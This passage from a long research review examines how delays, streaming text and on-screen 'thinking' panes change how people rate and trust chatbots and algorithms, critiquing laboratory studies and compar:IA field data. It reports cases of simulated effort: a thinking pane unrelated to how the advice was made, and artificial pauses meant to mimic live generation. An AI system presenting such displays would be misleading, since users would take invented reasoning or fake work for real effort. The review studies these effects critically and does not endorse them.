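The draft also describes a small study at another dining hall in which the food did not change. Forty-eight people rated a sandwich and the sandwich station, then ordered another sandwich for the next day. Half collected it straight from a cooler. The other half first stood in line, where they could watch the staff making sandwiches, and then collected theirs from the same cooler. Those who stood in line rated the station 0.27 points higher than the day before, and those who went straight to the cooler rated it 0.27 points lower. Both groups were about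 equally satisfied with the sandwich.

Staff had finished the sandwiches before anyone joined the line, so the work people watched was for somebody else's lunch, but it still raised their opinion of the station. Unlike the travel site's search, the work was real. The group that saw the work also waited in line while the other group didn't, so the study can't fully separate the effect of seeing the work from the effect of waiting.

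A laboratory experiment in the draft compared seeing the work with seeing only the worker. People watched a video of a sandwich order from the customer's point of view and rated the service. Those who saw the cook make the sandwich gave it an average of 5.33. Those who handed their order to the cook but didn't see the preparation gave it 3.97, and those who saw neither gave it 4.42, so seeing the cook alone evidently didn't raise ratings. But the researchers kept only the 86 of 160 people who had watched at least a minute of the video, and dropping that many after random assignment can leave groups that differ in other ways.

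### What the ratings can't settle

Because the researchers chose at random who saw the work, these experiments are good evidence that a display can change how much people value a service. They can't show whether the display is true, because customers see only the screen and will give two displays that look alike the same ratings whether or not a program is searching behind them. On the mock travel site, ratings rose even though every search was fictional.

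Buell and Norton distinguish the impression of effort from operational transparency, which is showing customers work the service really does. A travel site that needs 15 seconds to search every airline, and shows each one as it searches, gives an accurate impression of its work. If the search takes one second and the animation takes 15, customers may be just as pleased, but the site is idle for most of the wait.

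It is also unclear how far the effect extends to chatbots. Kruger's experiment with blurry images of armor suggests that it could be stronger there, because a traveler can compare fares at a glance while a chatbot user often can't judge the answer. But users may take a delay as a sign of trouble, as people did with slow forecasting algorithms, or may be used to fast replies. Buell and Norton doubted that Google search users, who expect results in a fraction of a second, would be happy after a 30-second wait, though they thought users would be happier if Google showed what it was searching.

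Participants in these website experiments also had a reason to sit through the wait because the researchers were paying them, whereas a chatbot user can close the window. They used each site only once or twice, but a chatbot user may see the same status message hundreds of times.

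## Laboratory experiments that delay a machine's answer or show it thinking

Buell and Norton's travel site got better ratings when it displayed its search. But a chatbot gives advice, and people can take an adviser's slowness as a sign of care or of difficulty. Researchers have slowed down algorithms and chatbots to see which interpretation is more common, and their results conflict. The largest set of studies found that people trust an algorithm less when it is slow.

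### Slow forecasts from people and from algorithms

Efendić and colleagues ran seven studies with 1,928 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined working in university admissions and having to predict how well students would do, or working in sales and having to predict how many boxes of a product would sell. Each participant considered six forecasts, either all from a human colleague or all from an algorithm called StatCast. Three supposedly arrived "straight away" and three "after a long pause". Participants rated the colleague's slow forecasts as more accurate than the quick ones, but StatCast's slow forecasts as less accurate.

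The third study, with 486 people, gives the average accuracy ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Forecaster | Quick forecasts | Slow forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Human colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Slowness raised the colleague's rating by 1.51 points and lowered the algorithm's by 0.22. The slow algorithm scored nearly as high as the slow colleague and far higher than the quick colleague.

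The same study tested an explanation based on how hard the task seems. About 81% of participants said predicting sales is difficult for a person, and 79% said it is easy for an algorithm. Efendić and colleagues argue that this difference explains why people took effort as a sign of accuracy only in humans.

This explains why people give a slow algorithm no credit for effort, but not why they rate it lower. If effort doesn't affect the rating, slowness should leave it unchanged. Efendić and colleagues acknowledge that there must be another cause and suggest that people may take slowness as a sign of a bug, though they didn't test this.

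Two smaller studies, with 100 people each, varied the difficulty directly. Participants read that the forecaster had nine or ten useful pieces of information, which made the forecast easy, or one or two, which made it very difficult. For difficult forecasts, people rated slow ones as more accurate than quick ones in both studies. For easy forecasts, they rated slow ones as less accurate in one study and about the same in the other. So how people judged slowness depended on difficulty. But slowness still helped the ratings of humans more than those of algorithms, which suggests that difficulty isn't the only reason people treat the two differently.

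In another study, 236 participants saw a real algorithm's predictions for 12 English football matches. With each prediction, half of them read that the algorithm had been fast, and the other half read that it had been slow. Participants rated the fast algorithm 0.44 points higher than the slow one on the first match and 0.78 points higher on the last. Ratings of the fast algorithm barely changed over the 12 matches, while ratings of the slow one fell.

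People also acted on these judgments when money was at stake. In the final study, 200 participants saw a response time beside each football prediction, roughly 1 to 3 seconds for the fast ones and 11 to 13 for the slow ones. They picked three predictions and earned five pence for each that came true. Fast predictions made up 63.5% of their picks. The share was 67.6% among Americans, who knew less about the English league, and 59.3% among Britons. People may rely more on speed when they know little about a subject, and they often ask chatbots about such subjects.

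To find out whether fast algorithms gain trust or slow ones lose it, the researchers asked people how likely they would be to ignore StatCast and consult a colleague. The average was 3.90 out of 7 after slow forecasts and 3.48 after fast ones. A separate group of 50 people, who heard nothing about speed, averaged 3.54. Since that is close to the figure for fast forecasts, the difference probably comes from slow algorithms losing trust.

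The researchers didn't find the penalty in every study. In a supplementary study, they described some forecasters as having average expertise, and participants rated slow forecasts from both humans and algorithms as more accurate than quick ones.

More importantly for chatbots, participants in these studies only read that StatCast had taken a long time and never waited for a forecast themselves. Some of the wording, such as "with a substantial lag", made the delay sound like a fault. That wording can't fully explain the penalty, because the final study gave plain numbers and still found one. But people who read that an algorithm took 12 seconds may react differently from people who wait that long.

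### Slow algorithms that people trusted more or judged better

Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion*, found nearly the opposite. In a laboratory experiment with money at stake, they gave 116 students advice from an AI system that took either a short or a long time to respond. The tasks called for either quick, intuitive thinking or slow, careful thinking. For both kinds of thinking, long response times went with lower algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice because it comes from an algorithm.

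Accepting more advice helps only if the advice is good. Park's 2020 master's thesis, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, examines good and bad advice separately. It describes online and in-person studies that Park and three co-authors had published in 2019 as *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*. Participants did simple visual recognition tasks with help from an algorithm that was either good or bad at them. When responses were slow, participants followed the good algorithm more and the bad one somewhat less.

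The delay made people better at telling the two algorithms apart, which is hard to explain as a labor illusion. If they had simply taken the delay as a sign of effort, they should have followed both algorithms more. Interviews suggested that people used the wait to think about the task and their own estimate, and to compare their method with the algorithm's. The user did the useful work during the delay, which is why some designers add pauses to make people reflect.

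The same process might explain Lebedeva and colleagues' result. If their AI system mostly gave good advice, students who had more time to think would have had more reason to accept it, whether or not they thought the machine was working hard.

### A two-second pause from a customer service chatbot

People's reactions to a delay may also depend on what they are used to. In *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2022) asked 202 participants, recruited from a pool of university students, to find a better mobile phone plan with a chatbot's help. The chatbot followed the same script for everyone, but it replied to some participants within 0.2 to 0.4 seconds and to others after 2.3 seconds on average. Participants then rated its social presence, the feeling of warm, human contact, on a seven-point scale.

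| Participants | Instant reply | Delayed reply |
|---|---|---|
| Had never used a chatbot | 3.12 | 3.80 |
| Had used chatbots before | 4.25 | 3.74 |

The researchers attribute the difference to people's expectations. People who have only chatted with humans expect a pause, because humans need time to read and type, while people who have used chatbots expect an immediate reply, because most chatbots at the time gave one.

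The two groups gave the delayed chatbot nearly the same rating, so they differed mainly in how they rated the instant one. The drop among experienced users was barely significant, with a 95% confidence interval of -1.02 to -0.01. The researchers couldn't assign experience at random, so some other difference between the groups may explain the result.

The delay made little difference to whether people wanted to use the chatbot. Novices' intention to use it was 4.20 with instant replies and 4.34 with delayed ones, while experienced users' was 4.66 and 4.58. Gnewuch and colleagues report that the delay affected intention indirectly, by changing social presence. But nobody varied social presence separately, so this claim has the same weakness as the chain of feelings in *The Labor Illusion*.

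Results from other chatbot experiments also conflict. In *Faster is Not Always Better*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues made the chatbot wait longer when the messages were more complex. Users found it more human and were more satisfied with the conversation. But according to Gnewuch and colleagues, Schanke and co-authors found in 2021 that a chatbot was less likable when it replied at the pace of someone typing 70 words a minute. In 1999, Moon found that replies were more persuasive after a medium delay than when they came instantly or after a long delay.

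The chatbots in these experiments predate ChatGPT and mostly followed scripts. An experienced user today may have spent many hours with reasoning models that take a minute to answer. Under the researchers' theory, such a user might find a 2-second reply to a hard question surprisingly fast.

### Holding back GPT-4o's answer

Tan and colleagues tested delays with GPT-4o, a modern language model, on tasks close to everyday use. Their 240 participants were American adults who used AI assistants at least once a month. About half did three creative tasks, such as writing a slogan for a product aimed at teachers. The rest did three advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who wanted to become a full-time artist. Participants could send the model as many prompts as they liked.

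Each answer began after the group's assigned wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds and appeared at 25 tokens a second in every group. During the wait, the screen showed a pulsing cursor but no message about thinking. At the end, participants rated the answers as a whole on seven qualities, each on a seven-point scale.

Thoughtfulness ratings averaged 5.76 in the 2-second group, 6.09 in the 9-second group and 6.11 in the 20-second group. Both longer waits scored significantly higher than the shortest, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. Usefulness rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9. The 20-second group's usefulness rating didn't differ significantly from either of the others, so there may be no peak at 9 seconds, although the paper describes one.

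The delay had no significant effect on the other five ratings, which covered clarity, relevance, understanding of the task, trust in the information and whether the answers met expectations. Average trust was between 5.80 and 6.19 in every group. The three groups also sent similar numbers of prompts, copied text about as often and found the tasks about equally demanding. Behavior varied more with the type of task. People doing creative tasks sent 6.2 prompts on average, compared with 5.1 for those doing advice tasks.

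The gains in thoughtfulness and usefulness ratings were small, each about a third of a standard deviation, and the length of the wait explained about 3% to 4% of the variation in those ratings. Tan and colleagues tested seven ratings, which makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance. With a standard correction for seven tests, the result for usefulness would no longer be significant and the one for thoughtfulness would be borderline. However, most scores were close to the top of the scale, which may have hidden part of the effect.

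The researchers also excluded 103 of the 343 people who finished. A server fault left 34 without a usable record, and six withdrew consent, failed an attention check or rushed. The other 63 were dropped because their median wait was more than 20% longer than intended. This rule is reasonable, since someone assigned to a 2-second wait who actually waits 5 seconds isn't testing a 2-second wait. But removing a fifth of the people with usable records can undo the balance that random assignment creates, for example if people with slow connections also tend to give different ratings.

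The rule was also stricter for short waits. It excluded participants in the 2-second group if their median wait exceeded 2.4 seconds, but allowed a median of up to 24 seconds in the 20-second group. The final groups were still nearly equal, with 79, 80 and 81 people, so either the rule removed similar numbers from each group or more people started out in the 2-second group.

### What people made of the wait

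Participants didn't always notice the delay. About 27% of the 2-second group reported noticing one, as did about two-thirds of the 9-second group and 81% of the 20-second group. Some of the others in the 20-second group may have thought the chatbot was thinking during the repeated waits, and so didn't consider them delays.

Tan and colleagues asked the 140 people who had noticed a delay how it affected them. The most common reply, from 63 people (45%), was that it made little or no difference. Forty-three (about 31%) described the chatbot as thinking or processing. About 14% said the wait was fine as long as the answer was good, and about 14% suspected a technical problem. One person in the 20-second group wrote that the response time "made me question if my internet cut off".

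The 43 people who mentioned thinking make up only 18% of all participants. That share could be too low, because the researchers put the question only to people who had noticed a delay. It could also be too high, because the question listed thoughtfulness among the qualities the delay might have affected, which may have suggested the idea to them.

The comments fit the idea that people take a pause as a sign of deliberation, but they don't prove that this belief raised the ratings. Participants may have marked quick answers down for seeming careless rather than marked slow ones up. The experiment can't separate these explanations because every group had some delay and nobody rated the answers without having waited for them.

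### Same model, different answers

Press reports made the experiment sound more tightly controlled than it was. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* states that people rated the slower chatbot more favorably "even when the actual content was identical". NYU Tandon's own account, *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, quotes Tan as saying that a pause can make "the same response feel more thoughtful and useful".

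All the answers came from GPT-4o, but they varied because participants wrote their own prompts and the model can word its reply differently even when the prompt is identical. With about 80 people in each group, random assignment should even out most of these differences.

It can't balance out differences that the delay itself caused. Twelve people, seven of them in the 20-second group, said the waits had changed how they used the chatbot. One in that group put as much information as possible into each prompt to avoid having to send another. Fuller prompts may well get better answers, so slow answers could have been rated higher partly because they were better. The effect is probably slight, because few people reported such changes, but a test with identical texts would rule it out.

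Tan and colleagues cite a study of image generators by Lee and co-authors. In it, users often took longer rendering times to mean that the AI was "thinking harder", and they sometimes rated the images more highly even though the images were identical.

### Showing the machine thinking

Most chatbots with reasoning models show more than a pulsing cursor during the wait. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested a thinking display on 234 American adults. Each person asked a chatbot for help with a habit they wanted to improve, such as going to bed earlier, and with a recent situation that had upset them. The chatbot gave a short suggestion each time.

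Two of the three groups saw a pane showing the chatbot "thinking" for five seconds before the suggestion. One of these groups saw supportive text about offering a safe space and validating the user's feelings, while the other saw expert text about relying on evidence and psychological studies. The third group saw no thinking.

The thinking text had no part in producing the advice. The researchers had GPT-4o write the thinking text as a statement of the chatbot's values and intentions, and generated the advice with a separate prompt that was identical for all three groups. Users who were promised "evidence-based strategies" in the thinking pane therefore got advice produced in the same way as everyone else's. If users took the pane as an account of how the chatbot reached its advice, it was close to a false report of work.

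| Average rating | Supportive thinking | Expert thinking | No thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0 to 100) | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0 to 100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Overall empathy (0 to 100) | 55.6 | 52.2 | 45.8 |
| Warmth (1 to 7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |
| Would use it again (1 to 7) | 4.36 | 4.24 | 3.79 |

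Compared with showing no thinking, the supportive pane significantly raised emotional responsiveness, overall empathy and warmth, while the expert pane significantly raised only understanding and trust. These gains were about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, somewhat larger than the effects of delay in Tan and colleagues' experiment. Neither pane significantly changed how competent the chatbot seemed or whether people would use it again.

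Three of the four questions behind the trust score were about whether the chatbot understood the person's goals, needs and intentions, and only one was about whether the person trusted it. So the expert pane may have made people feel understood without making them trust the advice much more.

A bigger problem with comparing either pane to no thinking is that the five-second pane appeared only in the two thinking groups, and the paper describes no matching wait for the third. The groups that saw thinking therefore probably waited longer, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the wait. A fairer control would have shown a blank pane or a typing indicator for five seconds. The comparison between the two thinking groups is sound because both had the same five-second pane. The supportive text scored about 10 points higher on emotional responsiveness, so the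 wording mattered apart from any effect of the wait.

The researchers tried a newer model, GPT-5, but rejected it because its replies took too long. They then added five seconds of thinking to the replies of a faster model.

Many participants took the pane as a sign of effort. One who saw the expert version wrote that the chatbot "was really processing before responding which gave me confidence". Another, in the group shown no thinking, complained that "the AI put minimal effort into its response". The same prompt produced the advice for both, so they were judging effort largely by the presentation.

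The pane could also backfire. Another participant in the expert group expected a strategic, personal reply from the on-screen text but received a basic suggestion, and wrote, "The effort displayed did not match the outcome." Buell and Norton saw something similar on their dating site, where a visible search followed by an unattractive match lowered ratings. Some people in the supportive group found the thinking patronizing or fake, and one was irritated by how long it took.

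### Other displays, and trust in wrong answers

Cox and colleagues also describe related experiments. Schmidmaier and co-authors replaced a chatbot's typing indicator with brief inner reflections, such as "That makes me sad", and users perceived the chatbot as more empathetic. In a 2024 study, Göldi and Rietsche showed a brain icon with statements of what the chatbot believed about the user, and people were more likely to feel it had behaved as they expected. Tan and colleagues cite evidence that even a simple line such as "Analyzing your request..." can raise trust during a pause.

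Wang and co-authors compared answers with no explanation, with step-by-step reasoning, and with references at the end. Users were more satisfied with references than with step-by-step reasoning or no explanation, perhaps because references gave them something to check.

Ratings like these don't measure whether a thinking display makes people believe wrong answers. Advice about bedtime habits is also unsuitable for testing this, because it is rarely clearly right or wrong. A better test uses tasks with known answers, as Park's did, and checks whether people follow bad advice more often when they see the display.

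Some of the closest evidence comes from a loan approval task by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), which Cox and colleagues also describe. People understood and trusted an AI assistant more when it explained its recommendations in conversation than when they got standard explanations, but they also relied on its recommendations too much. A reasoning trace isn't an explanation written for a user, but it could carry the same risk because it also gives people fluent text about how a machine supposedly reached its answer.

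The effect may depend on what users can do with the reasoning. Pang and co-authors let people inspect and edit a model's chain of reasoning while making a decision. People felt more confident and more in control, but also became more aware of the assumptions behind the answer. Seeing and editing those assumptions gives people a way to catch mistakes, which five seconds of reassuring text doesn't.

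### Why the experiments disagree

The length of the wait doesn't explain why people rate slower answers worse in some experiments and better in others, since similar waits have had opposite effects. In Efendić and colleagues' betting study, people rated predictions that took 11 to 13 seconds lower than ones that took 1 to 3. In Tan and colleagues' study, people found answers that took 9 seconds more thoughtful than ones that took 2.

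The type of task explains more. Most people think forecasting sales is easy for an algorithm, so a slow forecast suggests something is wrong. They may think writing a slogan or advising a friend is harder for a machine, in which case a pause would seem appropriate. Park's visual tasks partly fit too, since Efendić and colleagues name image recognition as easy for people but hard for algorithms. But Tan and colleagues didn't report asking participants how hard the tasks seemed for a chatbot, so this explanation is a guess. Perceived difficulty also can't explain why slowness made Park's participants follow a bad algorithm less.

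Expected speed is another plausible explanation, and the one Gnewuch and colleagues tested most directly. It also fits Buell and Norton's finding that people put up with a longer wait for flights than for dates. It fits the football study less well, because people who read only about slow predictions should have come to expect them by the twelfth match, but their ratings kept falling. They may have been comparing StatCast with computers in general, which they expect to be fast.

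The effect of a delay could also depend on whether people are judging text or a number. A forecast gives a reader almost nothing to inspect, so speed may be one of the few clues available. Kruger's participants likewise relied more on effort when the picture of the armor was blurry. A slogan can be judged by reading it, which would explain why delays had only small effects in Tan and colleagues' experiment. But this explains the size of an effect better than its direction. In Efendić and colleagues' first study, people saw no forecast, and in the second they saw a number, yet the penalty for slowness was about the same. Park's participants also judged an algorithm's estimates, but slowness helped them.

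Efendić and colleagues' participants only read about the delay, while participants in the studies by Park, by Gnewuch and colleagues, and by Tan and colleagues had to wait. People who wait can use the time to think and may come to see the pause as part of a conversation, whereas people who read "after an extensive delay" can judge only from that description.

Most of Efendić and colleagues' participants also saw fast and slow forecasts side by side, while each of Tan and colleagues' participants experienced only one speed. When Efendić and colleagues looked only at the first forecast each person saw in the side-by-side studies, the penalty for slow algorithms disappeared, so the comparison may have created much of the penalty. It can't have created all of it, because the football study still found a penalty, though a smaller one, on the first match, before anyone had seen a second prediction.

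To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary them within one experiment. For example, one group could wait for forecasts and another for written advice, while two other groups are told about the same waits. None of these experiments fully reproduces ordinary chatbot use, in which people wait for every answer and may see both quick and slow replies from the same product over a day.

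## Field data: the same answers delivered at different speeds

Data from ordinary chatbot use show what people do when nobody is paying them to wait. But slow answers also differ from fast ones in content, so if users seemed to prefer the slow ones, it might only be because those answers were better.

Chen and colleagues found two ways around this problem in the records of compar:IA, the French government's comparison site. In spring 2026, the site randomly showed visitors either a newly written answer or a stored copy of an earlier one. Over a longer period, busy servers slowed some answers regardless of the question. They also studied delays in several million ChatGPT replies.

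### How compar:IA works

The French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate run compar:IA to teach the public about language models and to collect data on which answers French speakers prefer. The site opened in October 2024 and had gathered over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026 (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*). Visitors need no account and receive no payment, and many come through schools and universities.

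A visitor types a prompt, and two models answer side by side. Both answers start to appear once both models have begun, and the site then displays each one's text as it arrives. The visitor can vote for one answer or call them equal, and can add labels such as "complete" or "superficial". The site reveals the models' names only after this feedback, and it uses the votes to rank them.

Termignon and colleagues, who built the site, thought speed might bias the votes. They wrote that "Faster responses may be perceived as more fluent or reliable" and that slow ones might lose favor whatever their content. Efendić and colleagues' studies of forecasting algorithms also suggest that people favor faster responses.

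### A replay that imitated a model writing

On March 16, 2026, the site began storing models' answers to opening prompts, to reduce its costs. It kept up to five recent answers for each combination of model and prompt, and deleted them after 48 hours without use. When a new visitor typed a prompt, the server chose at random, separately for each of the two models, whether to request a fresh answer or look for a stored answer from the same model to the same prompt. If it found a stored answer, it replayed it.

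The developers wanted a replay to look like a fresh answer. Their code split the stored text into pieces and paused for 0.2 seconds after each one. In the source code, they described these pauses as "small delays to mimic real streaming behavior". A longer answer had about fifteen pieces, so it would have taken about three seconds to appear.

This is a documented attempt to simulate generation. The model would have finished writing before those three seconds began, so the operator would have added the pauses deliberately, and the growing text would have suggested that the model was still working. The developers gave consistency as their reason, which is a fairly good one on a comparison site, because visitors are supposed to judge the text and a visible difference in delivery could distort their votes. Still, visitors would have had no way to tell simulated generation from real generation.

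The imitation failed because of a fault in the server. The server read both answers together and cancelled its wait for one model whenever the other produced text. It treated the pauses in a replay as waits, so new text from the other model cut them short. The median replay finished in 0.3 seconds, and three-quarters finished within 1.1 seconds. Fresh answers to the same set of prompts took a median of 4.3 seconds. The developers fixed the fault in October 2026, well after Chen and colleagues' study period ended on May 18.

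The fault turned a cost-saving measure into an experiment on streaming. The site showed nothing until both models had begun, so visitors waited equally long for the first words of both answers. The replayed answer then appeared almost at once, while the one beside it was usually still growing. The two answers therefore differed in how quickly their text appeared, not in the wait before it.

### How replays fared in the votes

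When visitors compared a replay with a fresh answer, the replay won 22% of the 474 votes that picked a winner.

That figure could mislead if replays were more common for certain prompts or models, so the researchers also compared answers to the same prompt and adjusted for the week and the pair of models. In this comparison, a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 17 to 34). An answer with an otherwise even chance of winning would win about one vote in four.

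The comparison depends on the random draw. The site's public records show which answers were replays, but not which fresh answers could have been replays. Chen and colleagues identified these by applying the site's storage rules to the records. They found 11,699 answers that the draw could have affected, and 65% of these were replays.

They then checked whether replays and fresh answers differed in ways that chance wouldn't produce. The two groups did differ across prompts, because some prompts had a larger share of replays than others. But among answers from the same model to the same prompt, whether an answer was a replay was unrelated to the time of day, the visitor's experience with the site, or the side of the screen. Replays were 1.3% longer on average, which should have helped them very slightly, because longer answers usually win more votes on this site. About 93% of replays matched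 an earlier fresh answer word for word. Most of the others probably repeated answers from conversations that the site had left out of the public release, for example because they contained personal data.

### The same text, shown both ways

Each replayed answer matched, word for word, one that an earlier visitor had watched stream onto the screen. For 265 texts, visitors cast decisive votes on both versions. With each text weighted equally, the streamed versions won 57% of decisive votes and the replays won 29%.

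This comparison rules out any difference in wording but loses some of the randomness. The streamed version came first, typically about an hour before the replay, and the two versions could face different opponents. Adjusting for the opposing model and the length of its answer made almost no difference. Among the 44 texts for which every appearance had been subject to the draw, the gap was again about 28 points, though this estimate was much less precise. The random-draw and identical-text comparisons have different weaknesses, so their nearly equal results are reassuring.

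Visitors who labeled their votes criticized the content of the replays. The table shows how a replay changed the result and the labels, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Answers to the same prompt | Identical text |
|---|---|---|
| Won the decisive vote | −25.8 | −29.8 |
| Called complete | −21.0 | −23.2 |
| Called superficial | +12.7 | +12.2 |
| Called incorrect | +8.0 | +7.0 |

Showing a text quickly doesn't make it less complete. A stored answer can go out of date, as one to "What is today's date?" would, but the penalty for replays was still 24.7 points when such questions were excluded. The labels don't prove that visitors believed a replay contained more errors, though. Labels were optional, and visitors picked them along with the vote, so some may have disliked the replay for another reason and chosen a label to justify the vote.

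The same model had written the replayed answer not long before, in response to the same question. A visitor who suspected that the answer was not newly written would have been right, but would have had no reason to think less of it.

### How large the penalty is in ordinary use

The 25.8-point figure applies only to visitors who picked a winner, and most didn't. Across all the answers that the draw could have affected, a replay lowered the share that won their comparison by 1.5 points and raised the share that lost by 2.3 points, from about 11% each without replays. Among visitors who voted, counting a tie as half a win reduces the penalty to 15.9 points.

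Part of the penalty also comes from the contrast between the two answers shown side by side. Visitors can give a thumbs-up to an individual answer, and they did so for 5.6% of answers when both were fresh. The rate for a replay was 3.0 percentage points lower when the answer beside it was fresh, but only 1.4 points lower when that answer was also a replay. Ordinary chatbot users see one answer at a time, so the 1.4-point drop is probably the better guide to how they would react.

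The prompts were also unusual, because an answer could be replayed only if somebody had recently asked the same model the same question. This favors short questions, such as the capital of France, and exercises that a teacher sets for a class. The ten most common prompts account for 62% of the answers. The penalty was still 24.3 points without the prompt that drew the most votes, so no single prompt explains the result. But the experiment provides little evidence about the long, personal questions that people often ask chatbots.

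The penalty still matters for rankings. If a site replays one model's answers more often than another's, the first model will lose votes for reasons unrelated to how well it writes.

### Effort or easier reading

The replay result resembles the labor illusion. As on Buell and Norton's travel site, people may have given credit for the work they could see.

But streaming differs from an animation of a flight search because the moving text is the answer itself. People may follow text more closely when it arrives at a readable pace, and skim it when it appears all at once. Chen and colleagues cite two experiments that support this explanation. In one, by Jin and Gong, people accepted AI responses more readily when the text appeared word by word than line by line, because they felt more absorbed in it. In the other, Zhou and co-authors showed people the same texts at different speeds. People rated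 quality highest and found reading most comfortable when the text appeared slightly faster than average reading speed. However, the effect on quality was small, while the penalty on compar:IA was large.

The penalty was 19 points for short answers and 48 for long ones. This might be because a long block is harder to read when it arrives all at once, or because a long text that appears in a third of a second looks more obviously prewritten. The trend itself is uncertain, since the penalty did not change significantly in a separate test based on each answer's likely length.

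Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to separate the two explanations. Every reader would get the same answer over the same total time. For some, the text would appear at a readable pace, and for others, most of it would appear in a burst at the end. The experimenters would tell half the readers in each group that software sets the pace and that it doesn't depend on how much work the model did.

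This disclosure should weaken people's preference for unfolding text if they prefer it because they take it as a sign of effort, but not if they prefer it because it is easier to read. The researchers would also ask readers how comfortable the text was to read, to check that the disclosure hadn't changed that. Before asking for any overall rating, they would ask how likely a particular claim in the answer was to be true. They would choose a claim already known to be true or false, so the experiment could show whether delivery changes what people believe or only how they explain their preferences.

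The results could still be ambiguous. Readers may keep treating moving text as a sign of work even after being told that it isn't one, so the preference could persist even if perceived effort causes it. Readers who learn that a pace is artificial might also lose goodwill, as Morales's customers did when a firm's effort seemed meant to persuade them. That loss would look like evidence for the effort explanation. Asking readers how much work they thought the model had done would help tell these cases apart.

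The October repair may offer a rougher test. Replays should now take about three seconds, as the developers first intended, so later votes could show whether the imitation removes the penalty. That is still much faster than anyone can read a long answer, so if the penalty disappeared, easier reading would be a less convincing explanation.

### When busy servers slow the writing

The replay experiment compares answers that are visibly written out with answers that show almost no writing. Chen and colleagues also studied answers that stream normally but take longer than usual, using 324,029 conversations from February 2025 to May 2026 in which both models wrote fresh answers. The median visitor waited 26 seconds for the slower of the two to finish.

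For each answer, the researchers estimated how long the same model normally took that month to write the same amount of text and reasoning. They counted an answer as slow if it took longer than this estimate. But slow answers might still differ in content from the others, because some kinds of text may take longer to produce.

The researchers dealt with this by using an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the wait but should have no other connection with what the visitor does. They chose congestion, measured by how slowly the same model answered other people on the same day. If a company's servers are overloaded on a Tuesday, for example, a student who asks about photosynthesis that day waits longer for reasons unrelated to the question. The researchers looked only at the part of the delay that congestion explains, which let them set aside differences between questions.

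The effect of waiting is then a ratio:

effect of the wait = change in behavior due to congestion ÷ change in the wait due to congestion

A typical rise in congestion made answers take about 10% longer and lowered the share of visitors who asked a second question by 0.19 percentage points. Scaled up to a wait twice as long, the drop is about 1.4 points. The simpler analysis, which uses every slow answer whatever the cause, gives a drop of 1.3 points.

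The method depends on congestion affecting visitors only through the wait, which is only roughly true. On congested days, prompts were about the same length and visitors had about the same experience, as the method requires. But the models produced slightly less reasoning, so their answers may have changed a little. Until the October repair, a slow provider could also delay other requests to the site, so visitors may have been reacting partly to a slow page.

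### Slower answers won no extra votes

In 80,205 decisive votes, the simpler analysis found practically no relationship between slowness and winning. If people took slow writing as a sign of care, slower answers should have won more often. The congestion analysis is less precise. Its 95% interval for a doubling of the wait runs from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4, which rules out a large benefit from slowness but not a small one.

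This result doesn't rule out a penalty for slower answers either. When the researchers didn't adjust for which side of the screen each model was on, slower answers won somewhat less often. The adjusted analysis is more careful, but neither analysis gives an operator any reason to slow down an answer that is already streaming.

This doesn't contradict Tan and colleagues' finding that a longer pause made answers seem more thoughtful. Their experiment delayed only the first word, whereas congestion on compar:IA lengthened the time to the last word. The site also holds both answers back until both models have begun, so one model's late start delays the other's answer too. Users therefore couldn't have favored the late starter for seeming to think before answering.

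### Long waits and follow-up questions

Longer waits made visitors less likely to ask another question after they got an answer. About 23% asked a second question, and each doubling of the wait lowered that share by 1.3 percentage points, which is a fairly small effect. The congestion estimate is also only just distinguishable from zero.

Visitors seem to have tolerated moderate waits and lost interest after very long ones, a pattern the average does not show. The researchers sorted conversations into ten groups, from the fastest to the slowest for their content. In the eight fastest groups, where median waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds, visitors were about equally likely to ask a second question. Compared with the fastest group, the share who did so was 0.9 points lower in the group with a median wait of 55 seconds and 3.6 points lower in the group with a median wait of 111 seconds. These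 figures come from the simpler analysis, so differences in content could explain some of the pattern.

When both answers are slow, votes can't show how much the wait puts visitors off. A visitor has to pick one answer or call them equal, even if the wait was so tedious that they then leave the site. A model could therefore rank highly on votes while many of its users gave up asking it questions.

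### Delays in everyday ChatGPT use

People visit compar:IA to test models, which may make them more patient than usual or more critical. Chen and colleagues therefore analyzed 4,378,514 replies from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, dated April 2023 to July 2025. The conversations came from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record them. Users talked to one model at a time and gave no ratings, so the only outcome was whether they sent another message.

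The median reply took 6 seconds, and users sent another message after 39% of replies. A reply that took 13 seconds instead of 6 lowered the chance of another message by about 0.9 percentage points in the simpler analysis and 1.2 in the congestion analysis.

The researchers measured congestion by the hour and compared different models within the same hour. This controls for general differences between busy and quiet times, such as how many Americans are online, but not for a surge of interest in one model, which could bring in different users as well as slow its replies.

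The congestion evidence comes mainly from the older GPT-3.5 models and from replies later in a conversation. For the GPT-4 family and o1, the estimate was slightly positive but too imprecise to show an effect in either direction. The congestion data are therefore weak evidence about how people respond to delays from today's models.

Longer waits also had a different effect than on compar:IA. Most of the fall occurred between the fastest tenth of replies and the next tenth, and even the slowest tenth was only 2.2 points below the fastest. Users who got nearly instant replies may have been in a rapid exchange that any pause would interrupt, but the records don't show why users stopped.

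Users may also stop because they have what they came for. Congestion shouldn't make an answer more satisfying, though, so the wait probably drove some people away. Nobody knows how much the questions they didn't ask mattered to them.

### Quick replies that customers took for a bot's

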